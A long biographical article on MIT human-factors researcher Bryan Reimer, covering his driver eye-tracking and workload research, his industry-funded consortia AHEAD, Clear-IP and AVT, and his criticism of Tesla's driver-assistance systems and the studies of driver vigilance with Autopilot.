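# Bryan Reimer: MIT researcher on drivers and vehicle automation

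## Education, arrival at MIT and work with Coughlin and Mehler

Bryan Reimer is a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the Center for Transportation and Logistics and its AgeLab. He studies how drivers pay attention and use their cars' automated features.

His field is human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use machines, and how to design machines to suit them. Much of his early research concerns cognitive workload, the mental effort a task demands. Researchers cannot observe that effort directly, so they infer it from how well a person performs, where the person looks, or bodily signals such as heart rate. These measures do not always agree. For example, a driver absorbed in a hands-free phone call may stay in the lane well but be slow to notice a child stepping off the kerb.

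Driver assistance, or partial automation, covers features that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. In automated driving, the system does the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a person supervising the road. Driver assistance therefore still leaves the driver a job, mostly watching, and how well people do it is a human factors question.

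### Rhode Island and the eye-tracking studies

Reimer earned all his degrees at the University of Rhode Island: a bachelor's in industrial engineering in 1997, a master's in manufacturing engineering in 1999, and a doctorate covering both fields in 2003. Some of his first publications were in these fields. An online bibliography titled *Bryan Reimer* starts with a 2001 paper on models for recycling discarded electronics, and a paper on truck sizes for collecting recyclables followed in 2006.

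Reimer's work first involved drivers in 2002. In *Glance analysis of driver eye movements to evaluate distraction* (Sodhi, Reimer and Llamazares, 2002), volunteers drove 22 miles on a preselected two-lane road wearing a head-mounted device that recorded their eye positions and pupil diameter. They tuned the radio, checked the rear-view mirror and odometer, and worked out a date for a meeting. Tuning the radio and checking the mirror produced longer fixations (periods when the eye rests on one point) off the road, but checking the odometer did not.

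While drivers worked out the date problem, by contrast, the distances their eyes moved between fixations varied less than in normal driving, a sign that their gaze had narrowed. Mental arithmetic gives a driver no reason to look away from the road, so a test that only timed glances away from it could miss this kind of distraction. The mirror result points to another problem with such a test, which could count a mirror check as distraction even though it is part of driving safely.

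In a companion paper, *On-road driver eye movement tracking using head-mounted devices* (2002), Sodhi, Reimer and colleagues worried that cars would become mobile offices, with a phone and a fax machine within the driver's reach. They also reported on the difficulties of collecting and analysing eye movements on the road. Analysis was harder to scale up because analysts had to watch video of the road with the driver's point of gaze laid over it and note by hand what the driver was looking at.

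In *Detecting eye movements in dynamic environments*, Reimer and Sodhi (2006) automated part of the analysis of drivers' eye movements. Their software sorted raw eye positions into fixations, smooth movements and saccades (fast jumps from one point to another), so analysts only had to search a limited set of places in the video. Reimer and Sodhi wanted data sets large enough to reveal subtle differences between drivers, roads and levels of distraction.

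### The AgeLab and the New England centre

After his doctorate, Reimer moved to the AgeLab, which the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics says began in 1999. The laboratory works with businesses, governments and charities to improve the lives of older people and those who care for them. Joseph Coughlin, who has taught transportation policy at MIT, founded the lab and directs it. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008), reported that he started it because people were living much longer but had not planned for the consequences. One of the questions he raised with the paper was "How are you going to get around?"

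In most of the United States, older people get around by car, which is how a laboratory on ageing came to study driving. The New England University Transportation Center's *Annual Report 2007-2008* put the share of Americans over 65 at just over 12 per cent in 2006 and projected that it would reach 20 per cent within about two decades. Cars were also gaining new technology. Dizikes (2010), writing for MIT, interviewed Coughlin in the week Coughlin testified on older drivers at a forum of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. Stopping older people from driving is not a simple remedy, because many depend on the car for their independence. PBS made the same point when it introduced a documentary about two drivers nearing their hundredth birthdays.

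The New England centre linked the AgeLab to federal transport research. MIT News reported that it was one of ten regional centres set up by the US Department of Transportation, which chose MIT to lead it on a theme that grew out of the AgeLab's work on ageing. Coughlin directed the centre and Reimer was associate director for research. According to the annual report, Reimer handled performance metrics, the website and the report itself, and spent up to a fifth of his time on the centre's business. Private sources supplied 74 per cent of the support for the centre's work, and Reimer later relied on private support to build his research consortia.

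He also ran a study there in which younger and older drivers in a simulator carried on a simulated mobile phone conversation. On average, heart rate rose among the younger drivers and did not change among the older ones. When Reimer looked for subgroups, he found that in both age groups some people's heart rates rose while others' held steady or fell. The age groups differed in how many people responded each way. The average for older drivers could therefore be misread as evidence that age blunts the body's response to mental effort. He then began a second phase to see whether a driver's style of response, as well as age, affected simulated driving.

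His MIT AgeLab profile, *Bryan Reimer*, still lists the associate directorship as a current post, but this is out of date. In June 2018 the department picked the University of Maine to lead the region's centre, after choosing MIT in five earlier rounds, the Associated Press (2018) reported. MIT was not among the partner universities that the new Transportation Infrastructure Durability Center (2018) announced. The New England centre now operates under the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which won a five-year, $15 million grant in February 2023, according to UMass Amherst's *USDOT Region 1*. UMass Amherst's leadership page lists Shannon Roberts as associate director and Coughlin as site director, but does not list Reimer. His post most likely lapsed when MIT's last grant ran out, in 2018 or not long after. He and his colleague Bruce Mehler still gave the centre as an affiliation on a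 2019 paper.

### Mehler and the measurement of workload

Mehler came to MIT from the medical device industry. He had studied psychology at Boston University and got as far as the doctoral qualifying examinations before changing career in 1986, according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *Bruce Mehler*. He was lead programmer on one of the first computer-based systems for clinical biofeedback, in which patients learn to control a bodily signal by watching a reading of it. He co-founded NeuroDyne Medical Corporation in 1993 and took a research appointment at MIT in 2007. MIT AgeLab's *Bruce Mehler* also lists him as a senior consultant to NeuroDyne, whose recording equipment the laboratory used in its test cars.

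He brought skill in taking clean physiological recordings from people who are moving about. Mehler, Reimer and Wang describe the routine in *A Comparison of Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability Indices*. Electrodes on the chest sampled the heart's electrical signal 250 times a second. Gold-plated sensors on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweat and so serves as a sign of arousal. Software marked each heartbeat, trained staff corrected skipped and double beats, and Mehler then rechecked every record himself.

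Mehler, Reimer and Coughlin reported the collaboration's main experiment on workload in *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures for Detecting Systematic Variations in Cognitive Demand* (2012). They wanted to know whether heart rate and skin conductance could distinguish several levels of mental effort on a real road, and whether the answer depended on age. Earlier research was little help, because a European project called HASTE had tried both measures in simulators and on the road and got contradictory results.

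They recruited 108 relatively healthy drivers, balanced between men and women, in three age groups: 20 to 29, 40 to 49 and 60 to 69. While driving, each person did the n-back, a memory task, at three levels of difficulty. A recorded voice reads out single digits, a little over two seconds apart in the AgeLab's usual version, and the driver answers aloud. At 0-back, the easiest level, the driver repeats each digit at once. At 1-back the driver gives the digit before the latest one, and at 2-back the digit two before it. For example, on hearing the 4 in the sequence 7, 3, 9, 4, a driver answers "4" at 0-back, "9" at 1-back and "3" at 2-back. At 2-back the driver must also keep the 9 and the 4 in mind for later answers. Listening and speaking stay almost the same across the levels, so the difference is mainly in the load on memory.

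Heart rate and skin conductance both rose by a statistically significant amount at each step. Skin conductance was lower overall in the two older groups, but the stepwise pattern held at every age. The measures of driving performance did not distinguish between the levels, so someone watching only how the car moved could not have ranked the drivers' increasing effort.

In the laboratory's earlier studies, everyone did the tasks in order from easiest to hardest, and skin conductance levelled off towards the end. Either the signal had reached a ceiling or people had got used to the exercise. *Impact of Cognitive Workload on Physiological Arousal and Performance* (Son, Mehler and colleagues, 2011) reports that when Mehler, Reimer and Coughlin shuffled the order and let drivers recover between tasks, the levelling-off disappeared and heart rate climbed in nearly a straight line.

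Son's group in South Korea then repeated the procedure in a simulator with 30 men, half aged 25 to 35 and half in their sixties. Compared with plain driving, heart rate rose by 1.5 beats per minute at 0-back, 3.4 at 1-back and 6.5 at 2-back. Skin conductance also rose, but the increase from 1-back to 2-back was not statistically significant. Both age groups drove more slowly during the tasks, but not in proportion to the difficulty. Coughlin, Mehler and Reimer were co-authors, so the replication was not fully independent of the AgeLab, but it was done in another country with another team's equipment.

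A rise of six or seven beats a minute is small compared with the differences between people. During plain driving, before any memory task, heart rates in the Korean sample had a standard deviation of 15 beats among the younger men and 11 among the older. A reading of 82 might therefore come from a hard task in one man and plain driving in another, so a system in a car would first have to learn each driver's normal level. The same difficulty arose in the 2012 experiment. Each measure worked well for groups, but Mehler and colleagues detected workload in individual drivers better when they considered the two together. Solovey, Zec and colleagues (2014), a team that included Reimer and Mehler, later applied machine learning to physiological and driving data and detected raised workload with up to 90 per cent accuracy.

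Another limit is that the drivers were healthy and none was over 69, which leaves out many of the people an ageing laboratory most wants to help. Reimer's phone study had also already shown that heart rate does not always rise with effort. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, a later paper from outside the AgeLab, treats cognitive load as several mental responses at once and notes that one physiological measure can track more than one of them. A faster pulse, for example, could reflect effort or worry about getting the digits wrong.

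Drivers don't normally recite digits, so Yang, Reimer and colleagues tested whether the result held for another kind of thinking in *A Field Study Assessing Driving Performance, Visual Attention, Heart Rate*. On a highway north of Boston, 36 drivers aged 60 to 75 did the 1-back task and a spatial task. In the spatial task, they heard a time, such as three twenty, and judged whether the hands of a clock would form an angle of less than 90 degrees. Both tasks raised heart rate and narrowed gaze to a similar degree. Gaze had narrowed in much the same way on the Rhode Island road when drivers were working out dates. Speed, steering and acceleration again showed no reliable change.

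That last finding could mean that the body gives early warning of trouble that does not yet show in the driving, or that the extra effort did no harm, since the driving stayed the same. Yang and colleagues conceded that the effect of workload on road safety "is not well established", though they cited studies linking higher demand to slower reactions and missed hazards. Steady driving on a quiet highway would rarely expose those failures, which favours the first interpretation but does not prove it.

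The papers also suggest a loose division of work. Mehler led the paper on heart rate and skin conductance from the large on-road study, and Reimer led a companion paper on drivers' eyes and driving performance, though he was also first author on some of the physiological work. Coughlin set the laboratory's direction and co-authored both papers. Reimer and Mehler have continued to work together. MIT AgeLab's *Transportation & Livable Communities* lists a 2025 paper they wrote with others on how drivers adapt to the safeguards in partial automation.

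*How Demanding Is “Just Driving”?* connects Mehler and Reimer's work with n-back digit tasks to vehicle automation. In the experiment, they had added a round of the tasks in a parked car to check whether movement was disturbing a new recording device. For the 12 people in the sample, ordinary highway driving with no added task produced about as much arousal as the 2-back task did in the parked car. The sample was small, and physical effort also raises heart rate, but Mehler and Reimer thought much of the load probably came from watching the road. Driver assistance takes over some of the steering and pedal work, but the driver still has to watch the road. They suggested that it may even add to this monitoring, because the driver must also supervise the system, and they left open whether such features reduce a driver's total workload at all.

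## The research consortia he founded and how they are funded

The workload experiments gave drivers set tasks on chosen roads. Researchers who want to learn how people use driver assistance on their own journeys have to record them for months in cars already on sale, which few university laboratories can afford. Reimer funds large projects through consortia, in which several companies, some of them competitors, pay for one research programme and share the results. He founded three at MIT: the Advanced Human Factors Evaluator for Attentional Demand (AHEAD), the Clear Information Presentation consortium (Clear-IP) and the Advanced Vehicle Technology (AVT) Consortium.

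### How a consortium works

Companies join to get knowledge they all need but couldn't easily produce alone. Carmakers want to know whether buyers understand a feature, while insurers want to know how it changes the risk of a claim. When the American insurer Travelers joined AVT, an executive said the company wanted to follow the technology and contribute its knowledge of risk, according to Coverager's *Travelers joins automated vehicle coalitions*.

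The fees, contracts and voting rules of Reimer's consortia are not public, so outsiders do not know exactly who picks the research questions. Other MIT consortia give some idea of the usual arrangement, though Reimer's may work differently. The MIT Kerberos Consortium, which develops security software, charges an annual fee that depends on membership category. In the late 1990s, a consortium on car electronics spent its fees on projects that had merit and interested as many members as possible, according to the MIT/Industry Consortium's *Current Research Units and MAESTrO Deliverable*. A steering committee of MIT staff and one representative from each company reviewed the proposals. MIT LEES, the laboratory that ran the consortium, listed "influence on research programs" among the benefits of joining.

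The terms for data are a little clearer. Full members may use AVT data for proprietary or other internal purposes, according to the main paper on its collection, *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017). By then, several members were already doing their own research with the data, some without MIT. Under MIT's *13.1 Intellectual Property*, MIT owns intellectual property that results from its resources, and sponsors get licences. For specified databases, sponsors can choose a royalty-free licence for internal and commercial use, according to MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*. MIT therefore probably owns the AVT recordings and licenses them to members, but the contract that would confirm this is not public. There is also no public rule on whether members may review or delay papers.

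### AHEAD and the measurement of attention

The AgeLab formed AHEAD in 2013 with DENSO, a Japanese car parts maker, and Touchstone Evaluations, a human factors firm in Detroit. Honda, Subaru and Jaguar Land Rover were the first partners when the founders announced the consortium in January 2014, according to The Auto Channel's *DENSO, MIT AgeLab and Touchstone Evaluations Establish New Consortium* (2014). The D then stood for "distraction", which the founders later changed to "demand".

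The new word reflected a change in the question. Most guidelines judge an in-car device by how long the driver looks away from the road, either per glance or in total. That suits a short task such as tuning a radio, but a driver who enters an address by voice may go through several exchanges, with brief looks at a screen in between. In *Evolving HMI assessment toward a multi-modal vision*, Reimer (2016) argued that measures designed for short tasks of looking and pressing may not suit long spoken ones. (HMI, or human-machine interface, means the screens, controls and voice systems a driver uses to operate the car.) His eye-tracking work in Rhode Island had already found a kind of distraction that timing glances could miss.

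AHEAD set out to replace separate fixed limits with a method that weighs one kind of demand on the driver against another. For example, moving a task from a touchscreen to a voice system demands less of a driver's eyes but may demand more of their memory. The consortium also wanted to account for drivers with too little to do, who often start a side task to stay alert. This matters more as cars do more of the driving.

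DENSO announced through PR Newswire (2017) that by January 2017 industry had invested $5 million in AHEAD, and Google and Panasonic had joined. The main product was a method for evaluating interfaces. According to MIT AgeLab's *Advanced Human Factors Evaluation for Automotive Demand (AHEAD) Consortium*, the method tracks the demands on a driver throughout an interaction and relates them to the driver's awareness of the road. The consortium was also developing a tool to estimate demand from early design sketches. Both sources describe the method as grounded in safety, but neither gives results showing that drivers crash less with interfaces that score well.

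AHEAD is still running. In 2024 its aim was a framework for supporting drivers' attention that companies could put into practice, according to MIT CTL's *AgeLab researcher Bryan Reimer named to US Department of Transportation innovation committee* (2024). (CTL is the Center for Transportation and Logistics.)

### Clear-IP and reading at a glance

Clear-IP grew out of a partnership with Monotype, a company that designs and licenses typefaces. In 2012 the AgeLab published a study of typefaces on car dashboards, and MIT News listed five Monotype employees among its authors. The consortium started in January 2017 with Monotype as a founding member, and Google also joined. Brewer reported in *MIT and Monotype launch major research into design and typography* (2017) that the consortium would study how quickly people take in text on phones, watches, advertisements and car displays. The researchers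 planned to vary the type's weight, width and spacing, the lighting, and whether the text was dark on light or light on dark.

MIT AgeLab's *Glance-Based Legibility* lists two papers from the collaboration with Monotype. One, from 2018, tested how text size and crowding affect reading at a glance, and the other, from 2020, compared the legibility of typefaces. Reimer co-authored both with Nadine Chahine, who spoke for Monotype at the launch. The papers are the most likely products of Clear-IP, although the AgeLab does not credit the consortium by name.

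Clear-IP seems to have ended, though MIT does not appear to have announced when or why. An older MIT AgeLab profile of Reimer names three consortia, but MIT's 2024 notice and his current MIT CTL profile, *Bryan Reimer, PhD*, name only AHEAD and AVT. In June 2024 Monotype joined a readability consortium at the University of Central Florida (UCF) that already had Google as a partner, according to UCF's *Monotype Joins The Readability Consortium to Advance Global Readability Research* (2024). Both Clear-IP sponsors thus came to support similar research at UCF, but UCF did not describe its consortium as a successor to Clear-IP.

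### AVT and the study of everyday driving

The AgeLab founded AVT in 2015 with Touchstone and Agero, a roadside assistance company. By 2016 its members included the suppliers Delphi and Autoliv, the insurer Liberty Mutual, and the carmakers Jaguar Land Rover and Toyota. Carmakers research a design at length before they sell it, but Reimer said in MIT CTL's podcast *The Road to Vehicle Automation* (2025) that very little was understood about what happened after the car was sold.

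The consortium's central project, the MIT-AVT study, is a naturalistic driving study, which records people's ordinary driving with cameras and vehicle sensors over weeks, months or years. Earlier large studies of this type concentrated on the seconds around crashes and near-crashes. Fridman and colleagues wanted to record whole trips to see when drivers turned automation on, how long they used it and where they looked while it was on.

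Some volunteers let the team keep recording equipment in their own cars for more than a year. Others borrowed an MIT car for about four weeks, which let the researchers watch people learn an unfamiliar system. Borrowers had to pass checks of their criminal and driving records and take training that included at least half an hour on a highway. They answered questionnaires before and after the loan and gave an interview at the end. The training made the loans safer, but it probably also taught borrowers more about their cars' features than most new owners know.

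By the August 2019 version of the paper, the team had equipped 29 vehicles: 23 Tesla Model S and Model X cars, two Volvo S90s, two Range Rover Evoques and two Cadillac CT6s. A small computer in the boot switched on with the car. It recorded video from three or four webcams, which faced the driver, the cabin, the road ahead and, in some cars, the instrument panel. It also logged location, acceleration and the messages between the car's electronic systems. The team blocked the computer from sending its own messages so that it could not interfere with the car.

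Back at MIT, the team discarded trips in which the driver had not consented, the car never moved or the recording lasted less than 30 seconds. Participants could also ask for trips to be deleted. Software then lined up the videos at 30 frames a second and matched each frame to the vehicle messages closest in time.

The 2019 totals were 122 drivers, 15,610 days of recording, 511,638 miles and 7.1 billion video frames. The face cameras produced 2.2 billion of those frames, or about 20,000 hours of video, far more than people could label by hand. Neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, therefore do much of the labelling. They estimate the driver's gaze direction and cognitive workload, track body position, detect objects in the road scene and read the instrument panel.

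People still have to supply the examples, and Fridman and colleagues thanked teams of human labellers at MIT and Touchstone. DriveSeg, a set of road videos that MIT and Toyota released free to researchers in June 2020, shows how much work labelling can take. For one part, people sorted every pixel in 5,000 frames, covering 2 minutes and 47 seconds of driving, into 12 classes of road object, according to EV Design and Manufacturing. The other part, 67 ten-second clips from AVT, combined software with human labelling.

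Some labels also depend on human judgement. In one AVT trial, 37 people drove MIT cars for four weeks and received 2,033 forward collision warnings. Analysts who watched the videos judged that about 92 per cent of the warnings were a nuisance or came when a crash was unlikely. For *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024), Biswas, Gideon and colleagues asked three observers whether the driver had needed the warning in 60 of these episodes. They then tested a system that took into account whether the driver had been watching the vehicle ahead. It identified 73 per cent of the cases in which most observers wanted a warning, compared with 40 per cent for a conventional system. However, it withheld unnecessary warnings less often, in 71 per cent of cases compared with 84 per cent. The researchers worked at Toyota's research institute and Carnegie Mellon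 University, so the paper also shows a member using the data without MIT.

MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (June 2025) put the collection at hundreds of terabytes and the membership at more than 25 organisations, but gave no new count of drivers or miles. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026) still used the 2019 totals. The paper's own data set covers 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, a far wider range than AVT's in 2019. It consists of 20-second clips around the moment when driver assistance is switched off and the driver takes back control. The clips show the road but not the driver's face, so AVT remains better suited to studying drivers' attention.

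Crashes are so rare that AVT, even at its present size, is a poor tool for finding out whether a feature prevents them. Reimer accepts this, and said in MIT CTL's *MIT Researchers Have Gathered Driver-assist Data That Others Are Now Looking for* (2022), "We're looking at fundamental behaviors that lead to crashes."

### Industry money and independence

Reimer's older AgeLab profile lists eight carmakers that have supported his work, including Toyota, Honda, Ford and BMW. It also lists parts suppliers, insurers, Google, Monotype, the US Department of Transportation and non-profits such as AARP, which represents older Americans. His current profile mentions more than 30 sponsors. Neither profile includes the amount each sponsor paid.

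The best argument for industry funding is that AVT might not exist without it. Reimer said in the MIT podcast that the study needs software engineering, data security and computing on a scale unusual for a university. According to Mehler, its recordings once took up more storage than any other project at MIT except astrophysics. Public money is not a dependable substitute. MIT lost the federal grant for the New England centre in 2018, and Automotive News' *MIT’s Bryan Reimer proposes a rethink on highly automated driving* described federal funding as precarious in AVT's tenth year. Working with industry also gives the researchers technical knowledge of production vehicles, and Fridman and colleagues described suppliers' insights as useful for analysis.

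Companies that help pay for research are more likely to use it. Toyota staff told MIT (2025) that AVT had helped them study how people use lane centring and adaptive cruise control. In separate work, Toyota and MIT studied how drivers and pedestrians signal to each other through movement, and this research informed Toyota's automated shuttle at the Tokyo Olympics and an international standard. Toyota and MIT both have reason to praise their collaboration, but others can inspect the standard.

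The case against industry funding is based on how such consortia work, not on any documented instance of a sponsor changing or blocking Reimer's research. Sponsors can help define a project. A Toyota engineer said that "a detailed contract with specific ongoing deliverables" guided DriveSeg, according to AutoVision News' *Free DriveSeg Video Data Set From MIT & Toyota*. That project produced a free data set. AHEAD is a more sensitive example because companies that sell in-car systems paid for a method meant to replace fixed limits on distraction. There were good scientific reasons to look beyond those limits, but a more flexible standard could also benefit the companies.

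Publication is harder for outsiders to judge. At the tenth anniversary, Reimer said that AVT had "published select outcomes", and MIT has not explained who selects them. The consortium could withhold an embarrassing finding even if everything it published were true. MIT's *Building an understanding of how drivers interact with emerging vehicle technologies* (2024) also describes a plan to compare manufacturers' systems and identify their most promising features. This comparison helps designers, but car buyers would also want to know about the worst features.

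Some of the published findings were unfavorable to sponsors, which suggests that funding did not simply protect them from criticism. Analysts rated most of the collision warnings they reviewed from Range Rover Evoques and Volvo S90s as unnecessary, and Reimer and Mehler co-authored the published ratings. Jaguar Land Rover, which makes the Evoque, was an AVT member, and Volvo appears on Reimer's list of sponsors. Tesla, which made most of the cars in the 2019 fleet, is not on the list. AVT was therefore not mainly studying its sponsors' products, though some of its money came from Tesla's competitors.

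AVT's papers carry a notice that members have not necessarily endorsed the conclusions. Access to the data would help readers more than the notice does, and outsiders have much less access than full members. The AVT clips in DriveSeg contain about three of every million frames the study had recorded by 2019. MIT has a good reason to withhold most of the video, because it shows volunteers' faces and journeys. That reason does not apply to the membership contracts, which would show how much say the sponsors have over topics and papers.

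## His public case on driver assistance, Tesla and robotaxis

Reimer has written for Forbes, and a *Profile* of him by PAVE, a campaign to educate people about automated vehicles, links to his contributor page there. He gave a 2018 TEDx talk titled "There's More to the Safety of Driverless Cars Than AI", and he often speaks to news organisations and motoring podcasts.

Reimer wants carmakers to put cooperation between driver and machine first for now, and told Automotive News that the allure of highly automated driving had distracted them. One tool for that cooperation is driver monitoring, which uses in-car sensors, usually cameras, to check whether the driver is attentive. When the AgeLab published a study of Tesla drivers in 2021, TechCrunch reported that the lab's researchers wanted cars to give drivers real-time feedback or adapt the automation to how attentive they were, according to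 MIT News.

Some companies with ties to Reimer would gain if the industry followed this advice. MIT CTL lists him on the research advisory board of Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment. He also advised Affectiva, whose software reads facial expressions, until the driver-monitoring company Smart Eye bought it. Several members of his consortia sell driver assistance.

Reimer argued in an engineering magazine against Level 3 cars, a halfway stage of automation, as Felts reported in *Bryan Reimer Argues Against "Level 3" Autonomous Vehicles*. A Level 3 car needs a person only in specific situations, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document. The person can stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals.

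Reimer doubts that there is a strong business case for robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver at the wheel to supervise. In an interview for Autoline's *Forget Robotaxis, Personal AVs Is Where It's At* (2025), he said that there could instead be huge demand for automated cars that people own. He therefore expects people to want automated driving eventually, but thinks the industry has more urgent work to do on the cars it already sells.

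### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Reimer's best-known target is Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, usually costs $99 a month. The driver enters a destination and the car drives there, but the driver must pay attention throughout, so FSD is driver assistance despite its name. Tesla reports more than 1.7 million active subscriptions, up 67 per cent from a year earlier, according to NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026).

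"It's not a technology that I would drive with," Reimer told NPR. He would not recommend it to his loved ones either, because a few safety gaps make him uncomfortable. He called the technology impressive and said it was getting better all the time, but he criticized Tesla for having "continually over-promised and under-delivered", starting with the technology's name.

Tesla says FSD is up to nine times safer than human driving. Reimer said nobody outside the company could verify this because Tesla releases so little data. To check it, a researcher would need to compare crash rates for similar roads, weather, drivers and cars. A new Tesla on a motorway will crash less often per mile than an old car in a city, whether a person or FSD is steering. The figure also covers FSD and its human supervisor together. When a driver grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the trip still counts as a safe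 one with FSD, so even a correct figure would not measure how safe the car is without a supervisor.

Tesla has withheld parts of the crash records that ought to help outsiders assess its driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, described how a 2024 Model Y left an interstate highway in Missouri, killing its driver. A month later, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that another Tesla had crossed a highway median and killed a man. In both cases Tesla told the authorities that driver assistance was on, but redacted details. Two crashes are too few to establish a crash rate, and the system may have been on without causing either of them. Without the full records, outsiders cannot tell what the system did or whether the driver had time to correct it.

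There is also some evidence that FSD makes errors that do not end in a crash. In *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, Woodard (2026) reported on a study in which FSD exceeded speed limits and misidentified road signs. Human drivers do both, which is the joke in Woodard's headline. An attentive supervisor can correct FSD's errors, but only by checking the car's speed and reading the signs as if driving.

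FSD has clear benefits for some older people. NPR's reporter rode with Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old who lives on a steep, winding road outside Denver. She had been in several minor collisions and then, two years ago, a serious crash while turning left. With FSD, she barely touches the wheel or pedals. She thinks the car makes safer choices than she would, and it lets her keep travelling. Her son, who suggested FSD, said it drives better than he does.

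Spalding's realistic alternatives to FSD are driving unaided or giving up her car, so a comparison with the average driver is of little use to her. FSD may well be safer than her own driving most of the time. The danger comes when she has to take over, because she would then rely on the same abilities that failed her at the left turn. Alexandra Mueller studies driver assistance at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that insurers fund. She told NPR that older drivers might not be ready or able to take control in an emergency. She also thought drivers in general grow complacent when a system is "good enough, often enough".

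### Whether people can supervise a system that rarely fails

Two papers by MIT researchers on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, seem to conflict about complacency. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues concluded that the drivers they studied stayed vigilant. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues found that drivers looked at the road less when Autopilot was on.

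Reimer is listed last on the 2021 paper, after Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon and Mehler. His part in the 2019 paper is less clear. It used AVT data, and he co-wrote the main description of how the consortium collects them. The online bibliography *Bryan Reimer* does not include the 2019 paper, but he may still have been a co-author, because Lex Fridman's group released it on its own MIT website, where an index of journals and conferences could easily miss it.

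Fridman's team studied disengagements, when control passes from Autopilot back to the driver. They examined 18,928 of them for "tricky situations" that could in theory have led to a crash, and found 8,729. Several people then judged whether each response had come in time, continuing until they agreed. The researchers called a driver functionally vigilant if the driver noticed critical signals and chose sensibly when to use Autopilot.

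By this measure drivers were vigilant every time. In *MIT Study*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, Rei broke down a slightly lower count of 8,682 situations. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 per cent of them and responded promptly in another 4.5 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent were classed as "other", and no driver responded slowly or missed a signal.

The perfect score is compatible with occasional lapses. The drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8 per cent) on Autopilot. When an event never occurs in a sample, a common rule puts the upper limit on its true rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the sample size. By that rule, drivers could miss as many as one situation every 37,500 miles on Autopilot. The limit should be higher, because the same drivers contributed many of the situations. One lapse in that distance might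 be tolerable for a single owner, but across more than a million cars it would happen many times a day.

The sampling also favoured good responses. If a driver failed to notice a hazard, left Autopilot on and came to no harm, the researchers had no disengagement to examine and could miss the inattention entirely.

Edward Niedermeyer made other criticisms in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. MIT had screened and trained the people who borrowed its cars, and had recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where many members admired the company and some held its shares. Such owners might drive more carefully than usual in a study that could make Autopilot look good. He also objected that the paper had not been peer-reviewed and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promoted the finding without its caveats.

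The researchers had acknowledged several of those caveats themselves, noting that Tesla owners were unusually keen on technology, that the sample had no teenage drivers and that vigilance might fade over a longer period. Niedermeyer's article included no response from Fridman, though Niedermeyer offered to publish one and disclosed that Fridman had earlier blocked him on Twitter. Autonocast's *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study* also criticised the paper, saying that its result contradicted all existing research on how people monitor automation. Niedermeyer co-hosts that podcast, so its criticism was not fully independent of his.

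One participant answered part of the criticism on Slashdot. The driver had responded to a flyer at a Tesla service centre, had cameras fitted in September 2016 and reported remembering them only about 1 per cent of the time. This is a single account, but it fits the usual experience that people stop noticing a camera after a few weeks. It does not address the objection about who volunteered.

Morando and colleagues studied 290 highway disengagements that drivers had initiated and that were not emergencies, and built a statistical model of where drivers looked before and after. With Autopilot on, glances away from the road lasted longer, and fewer of them were related to driving. The most frequent were towards the driver's lap or the central console, and 22 per cent of these lasted more than two seconds, the time a car at 65 miles an hour takes to travel about 190 feet.

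Drivers did not make up for this with longer looks at the road in between. Comparing the same person just before and just after a disengagement is a good way to rule out differences between drivers. But someone who has just taken the wheel may be unusually alert, which would exaggerate the contrast with ordinary driving.

The same four researchers followed 16 Tesla owners in *Visual attention and steering wheel control* to see whether attention declined the longer Autopilot stayed on. They found that glances down and towards the console increased immediately after drivers turned it on, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 per cent. Boredom builds up over time, so it cannot explain such a quick change. More likely, the owners already trusted the system and treated turning it on as permission to relax.

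Reimer told Wired that automation brought "lots of risks and lots of rewards", according to MIT News. Tesla's supporters thought that the press had reported only the risks. CleanTechnica (2021) complained of headlines claiming that Autopilot makes every owner inattentive. It fairly pointed out that looking away from the road does not automatically mean distraction, quoting a warning from the study by Morando and colleagues. They had also written that nobody knew how much attention a driver needs with automation to be as safe as in a conventional car. Loveday (2021), in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, found the results compelling but "pretty obvious".

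The two papers can both be right. A driver who looks at a phone on an empty stretch but looks up well before a difficult junction would score badly on glances and well on timely responses. The papers differ from the argument about FSD in how often the car needed help. Fridman's team found roughly one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot. The researchers suggested that drivers stayed vigilant partly because they met problems often enough to learn the system's limits and avoid trusting it too much. By the same reasoning, drivers would become less vigilant as the system improves.

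Drivers can supervise a system less well without having more crashes if the system also fails less often. The risk depends on how often the system fails multiplied by the share of failures the driver misses. If failures became 100 times rarer, drivers could miss up to 100 times as large a share of them before the total risk rose. Nobody outside Tesla has good measurements of either number for FSD.

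*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), a newer study by an IIHS and MIT team that included Reimer, shows how drivers adjust to the warnings meant to keep them attentive. The team gave 14 people with no experience of systems like Autopilot a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. When Autopilot registered a driver as disengaged, it issued a reminder. If the driver kept ignoring the reminders, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system.

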